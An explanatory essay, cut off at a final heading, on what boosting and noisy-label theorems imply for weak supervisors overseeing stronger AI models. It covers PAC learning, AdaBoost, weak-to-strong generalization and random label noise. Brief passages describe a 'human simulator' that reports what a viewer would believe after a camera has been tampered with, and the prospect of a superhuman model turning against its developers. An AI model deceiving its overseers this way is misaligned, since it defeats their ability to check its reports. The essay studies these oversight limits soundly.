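# Weak learnability and AI oversight: what boosting and noisy-label theorems guarantee about a model exceeding its supervisor

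## Weak learners, weak supervisors and what it means to exceed a supervisor

Computational learning theory uses mathematical proof to study what an algorithm can learn from examples, and how many examples and how much computing time it needs. In one of its best-known results, on boosting, *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) proved that an algorithm that does slightly better than guessing can be turned into one that is almost always right. Other theorems give conditions under which a learner finds the truth even though some of its examples are labeled incorrectly. In AI safety, the worry is that people, or models they trust, will have to judge AI systems more capable than themselves. Both kinds of result have been used to suggest, by analogy, that weak oversight might be enough.

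How far that hope is justified depends on two words, "weak" and "exceed", whose meanings shift between the theorems and the oversight problem.

### Learning from examples

The standard model of learning goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) introduces it with a small child and a picture book. An adult tells the child whether each picture shows a dog. Each picture is a case, and the correct answer, dog or no dog, is its true label. Some pictures appear more often than others, and these frequencies make up the distribution, written D. The child ends up with a rule for telling dogs from other things, called a hypothesis. The set of rules a learner can end up with is its hypothesis class, for instance all rules of the form "four legs and fur and no hooves".

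The error of a hypothesis h is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a fresh case from the same distribution:

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D and f the true rule.

A rule's error therefore depends on the distribution of examples as well as on the rule. Suppose a child's only mistake is to call wolves dogs. The child's error is 2% on a book in which one picture in fifty shows a wolf, and 30% on a book about northern forests in which three pictures in ten do.

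Valiant's criterion for successful learning is now called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The accuracy parameter ε is the largest error the hypothesis may have. With ε = 0.05, the child may misjudge one picture in twenty, which allows for mistakes on rare breeds it has never seen. The confidence parameter δ is the largest allowed probability that the error exceeds ε. With δ = 0.01, one child in a hundred may misjudge more than one picture in twenty, perhaps because every dog it saw was a poodle. An algorithm PAC-learns a class of rules if, for every distribution, every true rule in the class and every choice of ε and δ, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis whose error is at most ε.

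Valiant's original definition used a single parameter for both the allowed error and the allowed chance of failure. He illustrated it with an urn containing a known number, S, of marble types. The goal is to draw enough marbles that, with a probability above 99%, the types missing from the sample together make up less than 1% of the urn. For ten types, his bound is 2 × 100 × (10 + ln 100), or about 2,900 draws, regardless of how common each type is.

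For a finite hypothesis class H, and a learner that always finds a rule agreeing with all its examples, Servedio gives a sufficient number of examples:

m = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)).

A rule over ten yes-or-no features can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 20 × (10.99 + 4.61), so 312 examples are enough to choose among them. This holds only if all 312 labels are correct and the later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Servedio compares a breach of the second condition to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

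The formula also assumes that some function in the hypothesis class fits the true labels exactly, which theorists call the realisable setting. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and requires only that the learner's error rate be within ε of that of the best function in the class. If the best function errs on 8% of cases, an agnostic learner with ε = 0.02 may err on up to 10%. Agnostic learning tolerates labels that no function in the class fits, but its guarantee counts errors against the labels the learner received. If a fallible supervisor provided those labels, the guarantee bounds how often the learner disagrees with the supervisor rather than its error rate on the true labels.

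### A supervisor who is wrong on some cases

Developers steer language models largely by having people rate the models' answers, then training the models to give more of the kind rated highly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where this stops working. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, no human reviewer can reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Oversight in this sense means judging or training an AI system through people or models less capable than it is. The supervisor is the person or model that supplies the verdicts, and the student is the model trained on them. A weak label is the supervisor's answer, right or wrong. The true label is the correct answer, whether or not anyone can supply it.

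The more often a student agrees with its supervisor, the less their accuracies can differ. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the supervisor is right on 80% of cases, and the student learns to agree with it on 98%. The student's accuracy must then lie between 78% and 82%, because each disagreement either corrects a mistake or introduces one. To reach 90%, the student would have to disagree with the supervisor on at least 10% of cases, mostly where the supervisor is wrong, even though its training rewards agreement.

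Burns and colleagues point out that a student trained on weak labels could learn to imitate the supervisor, errors included. They also note that a large model that has already learned from vast amounts of text may have a good internal grasp of the task, in which case the supervisor only has to bring out what the model knows. They call the hoped-for outcome weak-to-strong generalization, in which a student trained only on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than that supervisor.

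Another way to respond to a weak supervisor is to make the supervisor better, for example by giving human reviewers an AI assistant that points out flaws. This kind of research is usually called scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Jan Leike, in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, expects developers to use the two approaches together.

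### A weak learner is not a weak supervisor

In boosting theory, "weak" describes the learning algorithm, not the labels it learns from. Schapire defines a weak learner as an algorithm that receives correctly labeled examples and, with high probability, outputs a hypothesis slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The hypothesis has accuracy 1/2 + γ, where γ is called the edge. The edge can be as small as one percentage point, as in Schapire's example of an algorithm that is correct on 51% of cases.

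When the supervisor is weak, some of the labels are false, even if the student is an excellent learner. Boosting theorems show how to improve a learner that makes poor use of correct labels, so without further argument they do not show that a student can overcome incorrect ones. Boosting uses the true labels in every round, because it compares each intermediate hypothesis with them to decide which examples the weak learner should see next. A supervisor with plenty of true labels could train the student on them directly and would hardly have an oversight problem.

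A weak supervisor may also fail the strongest condition in the definition of a weak learner, which is to do better than chance on every distribution of cases. Suppose a code reviewer recognises 1% of programs at sight, always judges those correctly, and guesses at random on the rest. The reviewer's accuracy is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 50.5%, which is better than chance, but it falls to 50% on a distribution that excludes the recognisable programs. Kearns (1988), in *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, constructed a learning problem with this structure. An algorithm can get slightly above 50% by knowing two special cases, but under a standard cryptographic assumption no efficient algorithm reaches even 51%. A supervisor with high average accuracy can fail the condition too. One who is right on 90% of today's cases but always wrong on one recognisable type has an accuracy of zero on a distribution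 made up of that type. Doing better than chance overall is therefore not enough to make a human overseer a weak learner.

### Three things "exceeding the supervisor" can mean

Sometimes the claim is only that the student is more accurate than the supervisor on the same cases. Even this modest claim is harder to establish than it looks. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example in which the labels and the trained student are identical in two worlds, but the student is more accurate than the supervisor in only one. Each case consists of three independent coin flips u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor reports 2u + z + v. The student can represent only combinations of u and z, so it learns 2u + z. The true value is u/2 + v in one world and −u/2 − v in the other. Because the answers are numbers, error here means the average squared distance from the true value.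 For independent flips, this is the sum of the squared coefficients left after subtracting the true value from the answer.

| True value | Supervisor's error | Error of student trained on the supervisor's labels | Error of student trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 1 |
| −(u/2 + v) | 11.25 | 8.25 | 1 |

In the upper row, the student has lost the supervisor's dependence on v, which was the one thing the supervisor got right. In the lower row, the supervisor had v backwards, so losing that dependence was an improvement. We cannot tell the two worlds apart from unlabelled cases, however many we have, so some information about the true values has to come from elsewhere.

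A more ambitious claim is that the student does as well as it would have done with true labels. The usual yardstick is the performance gap recovered, introduced by Burns and colleagues:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same student trained on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap. The lower row of the table, with errors in place of accuracies, gives 3/10.25, or 0.29: the student clearly beats its supervisor and remains far from what true labels would have achieved. The measure is also relative. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 62%, a student at 62% scores a perfect 1 while getting 38% of cases wrong.

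High scores on this measure are now possible in at least some settings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods, using two small language models as supervisor and student on a dataset of preferences between chat answers. The agents reached 0.97, while two human researchers who spent a week tuning earlier methods had reached 0.23. The agents could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the true labels still influenced which methods they chose. When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

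But people usually want oversight to ensure that the student does what its developers intended on cases nobody can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, show why accuracy on checkable cases does not guarantee this. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Its developers train it to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, in situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two kinds of model would do perfectly in this training. A "direct translator" reports what the system has itself worked out about the vault, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. If the diamond is stolen and the thief, or the system itself, has tampered with a camera so skilfully that no viewer would notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond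 is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Since both models fit the training cases equally well, even flawless labels on those cases give no reason to expect training to produce the direct translator. Flawed labels favour the human simulator, which reproduces the labeller's mistakes and so fits the data better. A student could thus recover the whole performance gap on every case with a known answer and still be a human simulator. Leike therefore calls reliance on weak-to-strong generalization for such tasks a "leap of faith on generalization". He adds that we should expect a superhuman model to recognise when its developers are taking that leap, which makes it a natural moment for the model to turn against them.

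### What to ask of each guarantee

A student that ends up more accurate than its labels must have another source of correct information. In boosting, that source is a supply of true labels. It can also be a limit on what the student is able to learn. The post *weak to strong generalization* (2025) compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot learn the typos, and so learns a mostly corrected text. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the advantages that the student has over its teacher in earlier theories, such as greater capacity, a different penalty on complicated solutions, or training that stops before the student learns the teacher's errors. Some of these advantages may not last. The 2025 post predicts that a student sufficiently stronger than its teacher will learn the typos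 too.

The kind of error a supervisor makes can matter more than the error rate. Suppose one reviewer presses the wrong button on a random tenth of all programs. Another errs only by approving every program with a certain type of security hole, and such programs also make up a tenth of the total. The first reviewer produces random label noise, in which every label has the same probability η, below one half, of being flipped. The second reviewer's errors are systematic, meaning that they depend on the program's content in a way a learner could predict, and a capable student can learn them as if they were part of the task. Burns and colleagues note that their weak models' errors depend on the case, and that such errors are much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

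Many guarantees also require errors to be independent, either across cases or across supervisors. Ten reviewers who learned from the same manual may all miss the same flaw. Comparing their verdicts will not reveal it. Li and Cai point out that disagreements among supervisors reveal only the errors they do not share.

Finally, a PAC-style guarantee covers only new cases from the distribution that supplied the examples. Oversight may violate this condition in two ways. First, developers train a model on work that people can judge and then want to use it for work that people cannot. A proof that error stays below 5% on programs people could review does not bound the error on programs they could not review. Second, the model itself produces the work that people judge, so the distribution can shift as the model changes.

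## The boosting theorem: from slightly better than chance to almost always right

### The question, and reasons to expect the answer no

Weak learnability began as a tool for proving that some classes of rules are too hard to learn. In the late 1980s, Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* showed that learning certain simple-looking classes of rules is as hard as breaking standard codes. In their argument, an eavesdropper, Eve, knows the public method for encrypting messages. She can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes, which gives her an unlimited supply of correctly labeled examples of decryption. If an algorithm could learn the decryption rule from these examples, Eve could use it to decrypt other people's messages.

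To make the result as strong as possible, Kearns and Valiant proved that even a slight advantage over guessing would break the code. For this they introduced the weak learner, which must run efficiently and do slightly better than guessing. Its edge may shrink as problems grow, but not below 1/p(n), where n is the size of the problem and p is a polynomial.

The definition led to what researchers called the hypothesis boosting problem. If an efficient algorithm can always do slightly better than chance on a class of rules, is there also an efficient algorithm that is almost always right? If so, any class that no efficient algorithm can learn to 99.9% accuracy would contain problems on which efficient algorithms do no better than a coin toss, at least for some distribution.

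There were reasons to expect that the answer was no. Kearns and Valiant had found a class of rules that efficient algorithms can learn weakly but not strongly when all cases are equally likely. Kearns also showed that the most obvious method, running the weak learner many times and taking a majority vote, fails. In his counterexample, each case has five yes-or-no features, and the true rule is "yes if feature 1 is present". The learner starts with a rule that requires all five features. It drops a feature whenever a yes-example lacks it, and stops once its rule accepts slightly more than half of the yes-examples. Feature 2 is missing from 51% of these examples, features 3 and 4 from 24% each, and feature 5 from only 1%. At least 99% of runs stop before dropping feature 5. These runs all wrongly reject the yes-examples that lack feature 5, so the majority vote does too, however many runs are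 combined.

Kearns did prove an easier case. Suppose a learner's hypotheses accept every sound program and reject at least a tenth of the flawed ones, whatever the distribution of flawed programs. We then train each new hypothesis only on the flawed programs that all earlier ones accepted, and accept a program only if every hypothesis accepts it. Each round removes at least a tenth of the remaining flawed programs, so fewer than 1% remain after 44 rounds. To train each new hypothesis, someone must know which of the accepted programs are flawed.

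Kearns showed that any proof for the general problem would have to use the learner's edge on every distribution, not only the one that supplies the examples. He suggested retraining the learner on examples that earlier hypotheses got wrong and then having the hypotheses vote, but he could not prove that this works.

### Schapire's three hypotheses

Schapire proved that weak and strong learnability are equivalent. His construction takes a learner whose error is at most α and runs it three times, each time on a different distribution. For example, suppose α is 0.4 and we have 1,000 typical cases.

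The learner first receives examples from the original distribution, D₁, and outputs a hypothesis h₁, which is right on 600 cases and wrong on 400.

Schapire chose the distribution D₂ so that h₁ is right on it exactly half the time. For each example, the algorithm flips a fair coin. On heads it draws from the original source until it finds a case that h₁ gets right, and on tails until it finds one that h₁ gets wrong. The 400 mistakes now make up half of the distribution, so the learner has to learn something that h₁ missed to do better than chance on D₂. Suppose its new hypothesis, h₂, is wrong on 40% of each group, or 240 of the cases that h₁ got right and 160 of those that h₁ got wrong.

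The distribution D₃ contains only the 480 cases on which h₁ and h₂ disagree. h₁ is wrong on 240 of them and h₂ is wrong on the other 240. The learner's hypothesis for D₃, called h₃, is wrong on at most 40% of the 480 cases, or 192.

The final rule is a majority vote. Where h₁ and h₂ agree, their shared answer wins, and it is wrong on the 160 cases that both got wrong. Where they disagree, h₃ decides, and it is wrong on 192. The vote therefore makes 352 mistakes, and the error has fallen from 0.40 to 0.352. The total would be the same if h₂ had made more of its mistakes in one group and fewer in the other. In general, the error of the vote is at most

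3α² − 2α³.

This is also the error of a majority vote among three judges who each err independently with probability α. The probability that exactly two are wrong is 3α²(1 − α), the probability that all three are wrong is α³, and the sum is 3α² − 2α³. Schapire gets the same result without assuming that the three hypotheses err independently. He does this through his choice of distributions, which is possible because the algorithm can identify which of h₁'s answers are wrong.

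A single round of this gains little, but the whole procedure can then be used as a slightly better learner. Calling that learner three times reduces the error from 0.352 to about 0.284. Further levels reduce it to 0.197, 0.101, 0.028 and 0.002, so six levels raise accuracy from 60% to 99.8%, using up to 3⁶ = 729 weak hypotheses. Progress is slowest near chance, where each level multiplies the edge over 50% accuracy by about 1.5, so a learner with 51% accuracy reaches only 51.5% after one level. Once the error is below a quarter, it falls much faster, because the new error is less than three times the square of the old one.

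### AdaBoost

Schapire's recursion was complicated, and Yoav Freund's more efficient method required users to know the weak learner's edge in advance. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduced AdaBoost, short for "adaptive boosting", which removed this requirement.

They introduce it with a gambler who asks an expert how to bet on horses. The expert cannot state a general strategy, but can always suggest a rule of thumb when shown the records of a particular set of races, such as betting on the horse that has recently won the most. The gambler has to decide which races to show the expert next and how to combine the resulting rules.

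AdaBoost starts with N examples and their true labels, and gives each example a weight of 1/N. Each round t then has four steps:

1. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and run the weak learner on the resulting distribution to get a hypothesis hₜ.
2. Add up the weights of the examples that hₜ gets wrong. This is its error, eₜ.
3. Compute βₜ = eₜ / (1 − eₜ), which is below 1 whenever hₜ does better than chance.
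4. Multiply the weight of every example that hₜ gets right by βₜ, and leave the other weights alone.

After T rounds, the hypotheses classify each case by a weighted vote in which hₜ has a weight of ln(1/βₜ).

Suppose again that there are 1,000 examples and that the first hypothesis gets 400 of them wrong. Then β₁ = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The total weight of the 600 examples it got right falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The 400 mistakes also have a total weight of 0.4, so the first hypothesis has an error of one half on the next distribution, just as h₁ did on D₂. Its weight in the final vote is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A hypothesis with an error of 0.1 would get a weight of about 2.2, and one that did no better than chance would get zero.

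The training error is the fraction of the N examples that the final vote gets wrong. If every hypothesis has an edge of at least γ on the distribution it was trained on, Freund and Schapire's bound is

training error ≤ exp(−2γ²T).

The proof compares the total weight of all the examples with the weight of those the final vote gets wrong. It is easiest to follow when every hypothesis has an error of exactly 0.4. In each round, the examples that the hypothesis gets right hold 60% of the total weight and lose a third of it, so the total falls to 0.8 of what it was. If the final vote gets an example wrong, at least half of the hypotheses were wrong about it, so its weight shrank in at most half of the rounds. On average it kept at least √(2/3), or about 0.816, of its weight per round. The misclassified examples cannot weigh more than all the examples together, so their share of the training set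 after T rounds is at most (0.8/0.816)ᵀ. This bound falls by about 2% per round.

With γ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the bound drops below 0.001 once T exceeds ln(1,000)/0.02 = 345.4. The training error is a multiple of 0.001, so it must be zero after 346 rounds. With a million examples, this would take 691 rounds. The size of the edge has a much larger effect than the number of examples. With γ = 0.01, it takes about 34,500 rounds even for 1,000 examples.

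If T independent judges are each right with probability 1/2 + γ, the probability that most of them are wrong is also at most exp(−2γ²T). AdaBoost's training error has the same bound, even though its hypotheses need not be independent.

Zero training error would be worth little if the vote had only memorised its examples. In Schapire's original construction this problem does not arise, because the algorithm draws fresh examples at every stage and the bound applies to new cases directly. For AdaBoost, Freund and Schapire argue that a vote among a limited number of simple rules is itself fairly simple, and that a simple rule that fits many examples will probably fit new ones. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. If the weak hypotheses come from a class of VC dimension d, the votes have a VC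 dimension of at most

2(d + 1)(T + 1) log₂(e(T + 1)),

where e is the base of the natural logarithm.

With d = 2 and T = 346 this is about 20,600, so 1,000 examples are far too few for the argument to guarantee anything. AdaBoost usually does better in practice. In early experiments, the error on new cases often kept falling, or at least did not rise, even after hundreds of rounds. A common explanation is that more rounds widen the vote's majority for the correct answer on the training examples, and that votes with wide majorities tend to stay accurate on new cases.

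### What an edge on every distribution implies

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, showed that the existence of a good vote follows from a theorem about games. In their game, one player chooses a distribution over cases, and the other chooses a hypothesis to classify them. The first player tries to maximize the hypothesis's error, and the second tries to minimize it. If the class of hypotheses has an edge of γ on every distribution, the second player can always find a hypothesis with an error of at most 1/2 − γ after seeing the distribution.

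John von Neumann's minmax theorem implies that moving second gives no advantage in such a game if players can choose their moves at random. The hypothesis player can therefore announce a mixture of hypotheses in advance and still be wrong with probability at most 1/2 − γ on every case the opponent might choose. The probabilities in this mixture can serve as weights in a vote. For each case, hypotheses with at least 1/2 + γ of the weight give the right answer, so that answer wins by a margin of at least 2γ.

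A small example shows why the condition must hold on every distribution. Take three cases and three rules, each wrong on a different case and right on the other two. Under any distribution, at least one case has probability at most 1/3, so the rule that is wrong on that case has accuracy at least 2/3 and an edge of at least 1/6. If the three rules vote with equal weight, every case gets two correct votes and one incorrect one, which gives a margin of 1/3, twice the minimum edge.

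Suppose we add a fourth case that all three rules get wrong, and give it a probability of 10% and each of the other cases 30%. Each rule is still right 60% of the time, so it has an edge of 0.1 on this distribution. But no weighted vote among these rules can get the fourth case right, and every rule has an accuracy of zero on a distribution that contains only that case.

Kakade's lecture notes, *Boosting*, prove that the converse also holds. If a class of hypotheses includes the opposite of each of its members, then it has an edge of γ on every distribution over the training cases if and only if some weighted vote of its hypotheses is right on every case with a margin of at least 2γ. Kakade remarks that the weak-learning assumption is considerably stronger than one might think. Making it means assuming that some combination of the learner's own rules gives the true answer on every training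 case. Boosting finds such a combination efficiently, using the true labels.

### When the labels come from a supervisor

An overseer relying on the theorem therefore needs true labels for all the training cases. A faster version of Schapire's construction deliberately adds mistakes to h₁ during training, which requires the algorithm to know the right answers. Training h₃ also requires true labels for the cases on which h₁ and h₂ disagree, although those cases can be found without labels.

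Suppose a supervisor reviews 1,000 programs and judges 950 of them correctly. The other 50 contain a recognisable type of security hole, and the supervisor approves every one. The supervisor's average edge is 0.45. If we had true labels and used the supervisor's verdicts as AdaBoost's first hypothesis, we would discover the blind spot in one round. The error is 0.05, so β is 1/19, and the 50 missed programs go from 5% of the total weight to 50%. The supervisor has no edge on this new distribution. The next round would then need a rule that does better than chance on it, such as "reject programs with this hole and approve the rest".

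Without true labels, we can compare the supervisor's verdicts only with themselves, so the measured error is zero. With no measured mistakes, boosting never gives the 50 programs more weight than the others.

The outcome can be even worse if we use boosting to train a student on the supervisor's verdicts. Suppose the student's first hypothesis is right about all 1,000 programs. It disagrees with the supervisor on the 50 programs with the hole, so AdaBoost records an error of 5% and raises those programs to half of the total weight. The next hypothesis can gain an edge by approving programs with the hole. If the learner keeps finding an edge of this kind, the bound ensures that the final vote agrees with the supervisor on every program, and the student's true accuracy falls from 100% to 95%. The theorem still holds, because the error it drives to zero is disagreement with the supervisor. This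 outcome is easy to reach because a simple rule describes the supervisor's mistakes. Mistakes scattered at random cause different problems for boosting.

A small number of true labels could prevent this. If experts checked 60 of the programs at random, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one had the hole. This helps oversight where experts can establish the truth with effort, but not where nobody can judge the work reliably.

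### Where the edge runs out

Even with true labels, boosting works only as long as the learner keeps finding an edge, and each round makes this harder by shifting weight to the cases that earlier hypotheses got wrong. When they introduced AdaBoost, Freund and Schapire expected the weak learner's error to grow as the distributions moved further from the original one. AdaBoost does not need an edge on every conceivable distribution, only on those it generates. But the edges must not shrink too quickly. When they differ between rounds, the bound becomes

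exp(−2(γ₁² + γ₂² + … + γ_T²)).

If the edge starts at 0.1 and halves every round, the squared edges sum to less than 0.0134, and the bound stays above 97%. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about the final vote, even though every hypothesis does better than chance.

One reason to expect a human overseer's edge to shrink in this way is that the cases earlier hypotheses got wrong will often be the difficult ones, on which the overseer's judgment is least reliable. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) argues that supervision on tasks beyond the supervisor's ability can be noisy, incomplete or systematically wrong. It therefore proposes asking weak supervisors to critique a model's work, because they can give useful criticism without solving or judging the whole task.

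Boosting has a stricter requirement when verdicts have more than two options. If we measure only the error rate, it needs an accuracy above one half, however many labels there are. Freund and Schapire describe a problem with three labels, one of which is easy to recognise while the other two are hard to tell apart. A code reviewer would face this problem if they could always recognise a sound program but could only guess whether a flawed one was the result of an accident or of sabotage. The reviewer would be right at least half the time on every distribution, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Boosting still could not turn these verdicts into an accurate classifier, because reweighting the programs would not give the reviewer any new information about sabotage. Freund and Schapire also give a version of AdaBoost that puts extra weight on particular pairs of labels, but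 it needs a learner that can tell the difficult pairs apart slightly better than chance.

### Where true labels exist

Boosting can still be useful in oversight despite these limits. Suppose a developer plants known flaws in some of 1,000 programs and leaves the rest sound, so every program's true label is known. If a learner can always find a crude flaw detector that is right 60% of the time on whatever weighting of the programs AdaBoost produces, 346 rounds are enough for the detectors' combined vote to classify all 1,000 programs correctly. With enough programs, the vote will also be accurate on new ones from the same distribution. The guarantee does not cover flaws unlike any the developer thought to plant, which a capable model might write.

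Researchers have also used boosting to build better supervisors for stronger models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) mentions earlier work that combined several weak models with AdaBoost. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combines weak language models token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and uses the combined model to supervise a stronger student. How much boosting can improve such a supervisor depends on the labels used to weight its members, because a weak model's mistake will not count as one if the labels contain the same mistake.

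## Labels flipped by chance

If a supervisor's mistakes fall at random, a student trained only on the supervisor's labels can become far more accurate than the supervisor. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) proves this for a simple model of error. Its example is a customs official learning to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, inspectors search every traveller's luggage and report who was smuggling. They sometimes miss a hidden stash, or blame an innocent traveller for something another person put in the bag. These mistakes are random label noise, meaning that the error rate η is the same for every traveller and one mistake does not make another more likely.

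A learner that looks for a rule agreeing with every example can fail if a single label is wrong, because its class may contain no such rule. Angluin and Laird's learner instead picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples.

### Why the true rule disagrees least

Suppose a rule has a true error of e. It disagrees with a noisy label either when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

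disagreement = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e.

Blum (2022), in *Learning from noisy data, intro to SQ model*, asks whether a learner can plausibly get closer to the truth than its data are. It can when labels are flipped by chance, because a rule's expected disagreement with the labels rises with its true error. Suppose a code reviewer labels 1,000 programs, each with probability η = 0.3 of being labeled wrongly, and a rule is wrong about 100 of them. On average, the rule disagrees with the reviewer on 70 of those 100 programs and on 270 of the other 900, or 34% of the total. The true rule disagrees on only 30%. Every percentage point of true error adds 0.4 points of disagreement, so the rule that agrees best with the reviewer on average is the true one.

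As η approaches one half the line flattens, and it takes more examples to tell a good rule from a bad one. Angluin and Laird's argument shows that, for a class of N rules, it is enough to have

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. For the 59,049 rules over ten yes-or-no features, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about 13,000 examples when η is close to zero, 81,000 when η = 0.3 and 1.3 million when η = 0.45. Laird later improved the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε, and *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the improved bound to infinite classes of finite VC dimension. The factor of 1/(1 − 2η)² remains.

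The student does not need to know η. Since the true rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels and every other rule disagrees with at least as many, the smallest disagreement rate in the class estimates the supervisor's error rate. This requires that the class contain the true rule and not be so rich that the student can memorise the labels.

### When the student can predict the errors

Now suppose the reviewer still gets 30% of the programs wrong, but these are exactly the programs that use a certain library. The reviewer approves every flawed program among them and rejects every sound one. If the student can tell which programs use the library, the ranking of the rules reverses.

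| Student's rule | True error | Disagreement if 30% of labels flip at random | Disagreement if the reviewer always mislabels one 30% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Correct on half of the region and everywhere else | 15% | 36% | 15% |
| Copy of the reviewer, wrong on the whole region | 30% | 42% | 0% |

The reviewer's error rate is the same in both columns. When labels are flipped at random, trying to copy the reviewer's errors increases the student's disagreement with the labels, because the errors follow no pattern. When the reviewer is instead always wrong in a fixed region, each error the student corrects there increases that disagreement. The smallest disagreement is then zero, so using it to estimate the reviewer's error rate wrongly suggests that the reviewer makes no errors.

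The errors do not have to be this regular for the learner to choose the wrong rule. Angluin and Laird give an example, restated here with two kinds of traveller, all of them smugglers. The first kind makes up 10% of travellers. Inspectors wrongly clear 60% of the first kind and 48% of the second. The true rule, "everyone is a smuggler", disagrees with the 49.2% of reports that are false. A rule that clears the first kind disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner chooses it. An average error rate below one half is therefore not enough. The labels have to be right more often than wrong on each kind of case the student can distinguish.

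### Finding the true rule in reasonable time

Even when labels are flipped at random, finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels may take too long. Angluin and Laird proved that this task is NP-complete for rules that only list the features a case must have, so no polynomial-time algorithm can always solve it unless P = NP.

For many classes, this problem can be avoided. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* notes that some learning algorithms fail because they make drastic changes after one example, which may have a false label. It describes algorithms that instead use only probabilities estimated from many examples. Suppose such an algorithm needs to estimate what share of the programs that access the network are flawed, and a reviewer with η = 0.3 has labelled 58% of them flawed. The true share q satisfies 0.58 = 0.3 + 0.4q, so it is 70%. The algorithm can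 correct all of its estimates in this way and then proceed as if the labels were true. Chan (2021), in *Random Classification Noise model*, shows that this again increases the number of examples needed by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)².

The correction relies on the reviewer having the same error rate everywhere. If the reviewer errs on only 10% of the programs that access the network, the true share is 60%, and the corrected estimate is less accurate than the raw 58%.

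### How random flips mislead boosting

AdaBoost shifts weight to the examples that earlier hypotheses got wrong, so it can keep adding weight to examples with false labels. Researchers noticed early on that AdaBoost can do badly on noisy data. They usually blamed the exponential growth of its weights, and some designed boosters whose weights grow more slowly, such as LogitBoost and MadaBoost. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that slower growth does not solve the problem.

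The two possible labels are y = +1 and y = −1, and F(x) is the weighted vote on case x, so yF(x) is positive when the vote agrees with the label. The boosters considered here choose the vote's weights to minimise the average of φ(yF(x)) over the examples, where φ, called the potential, is a smooth stand-in for counting disagreements. AdaBoost uses φ(z) = e⁻ᶻ and LogitBoost uses φ(z) = ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both functions fall towards zero as the vote agrees more strongly with the label. They are also convex, so the penalty for disagreeing with a label keeps growing at least in proportion to the vote's confidence.

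Long and Servedio's theorem covers every convex potential of this kind and every noise rate between zero and one half. For each combination, there is a set of four cases that a vote of two weak hypotheses can classify perfectly. But when labels are flipped at random, the vote that minimises the potential gets two of the four wrong. The four cases depend on the potential and the noise rate, so the theorem does not imply that boosting fails on every dataset.

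In the construction, the hypotheses h₁ and h₂ give answers between −1 and 1, and the true label is +1 in every case.

| Case | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| "Large margin" | 1 | 0 |
| "Puller" | γ | 5γ |
| "Penalizer" (two copies) | γ | −γ |

h₁ is positive on all four cases, so the booster could classify them all correctly using h₁ alone. But some copies of the large-margin case have a false label, and a heavy weight on h₁ makes the vote strongly contradict those labels. With AdaBoost's potential, η = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this limits the weight of h₁ to about 1.1. With no weight on h₂, the vote on the other three cases would be barely above zero. Weight on h₂ raises the vote on the puller five times as much as it lowers the vote on each penalizer, so the booster gives h₂ a weight of about 10.4. The vote is now 1.13 on the large-margin case and 0.53 on the puller, but −0.09 on the penalizers, so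 the booster misclassifies them.

The booster worked as designed, by minimizing average potential. Its vote has an average potential of about 0.864, while no vote that gets all four cases right can go below 0.887. Minimizing disagreements with the noisy labels would have led to the right answer, because the true rule disagrees with 10% of them and the booster's vote with 50%.

Stopping early does not help, because Long and Servedio can rotate the cases so that the booster reaches the bad vote in its first round. Setting a fixed limit on the total weight of the vote also fails, on a similar dataset. Long and Servedio also ran experiments with ordinary yes-or-no hypotheses, which the theorem does not cover. In each of 100 datasets, a simple majority of 21 features gave the true label of all 4,000 examples. After they flipped 10% of the labels at random, the average training error was 33% for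 AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost.

### Is convexity to blame?

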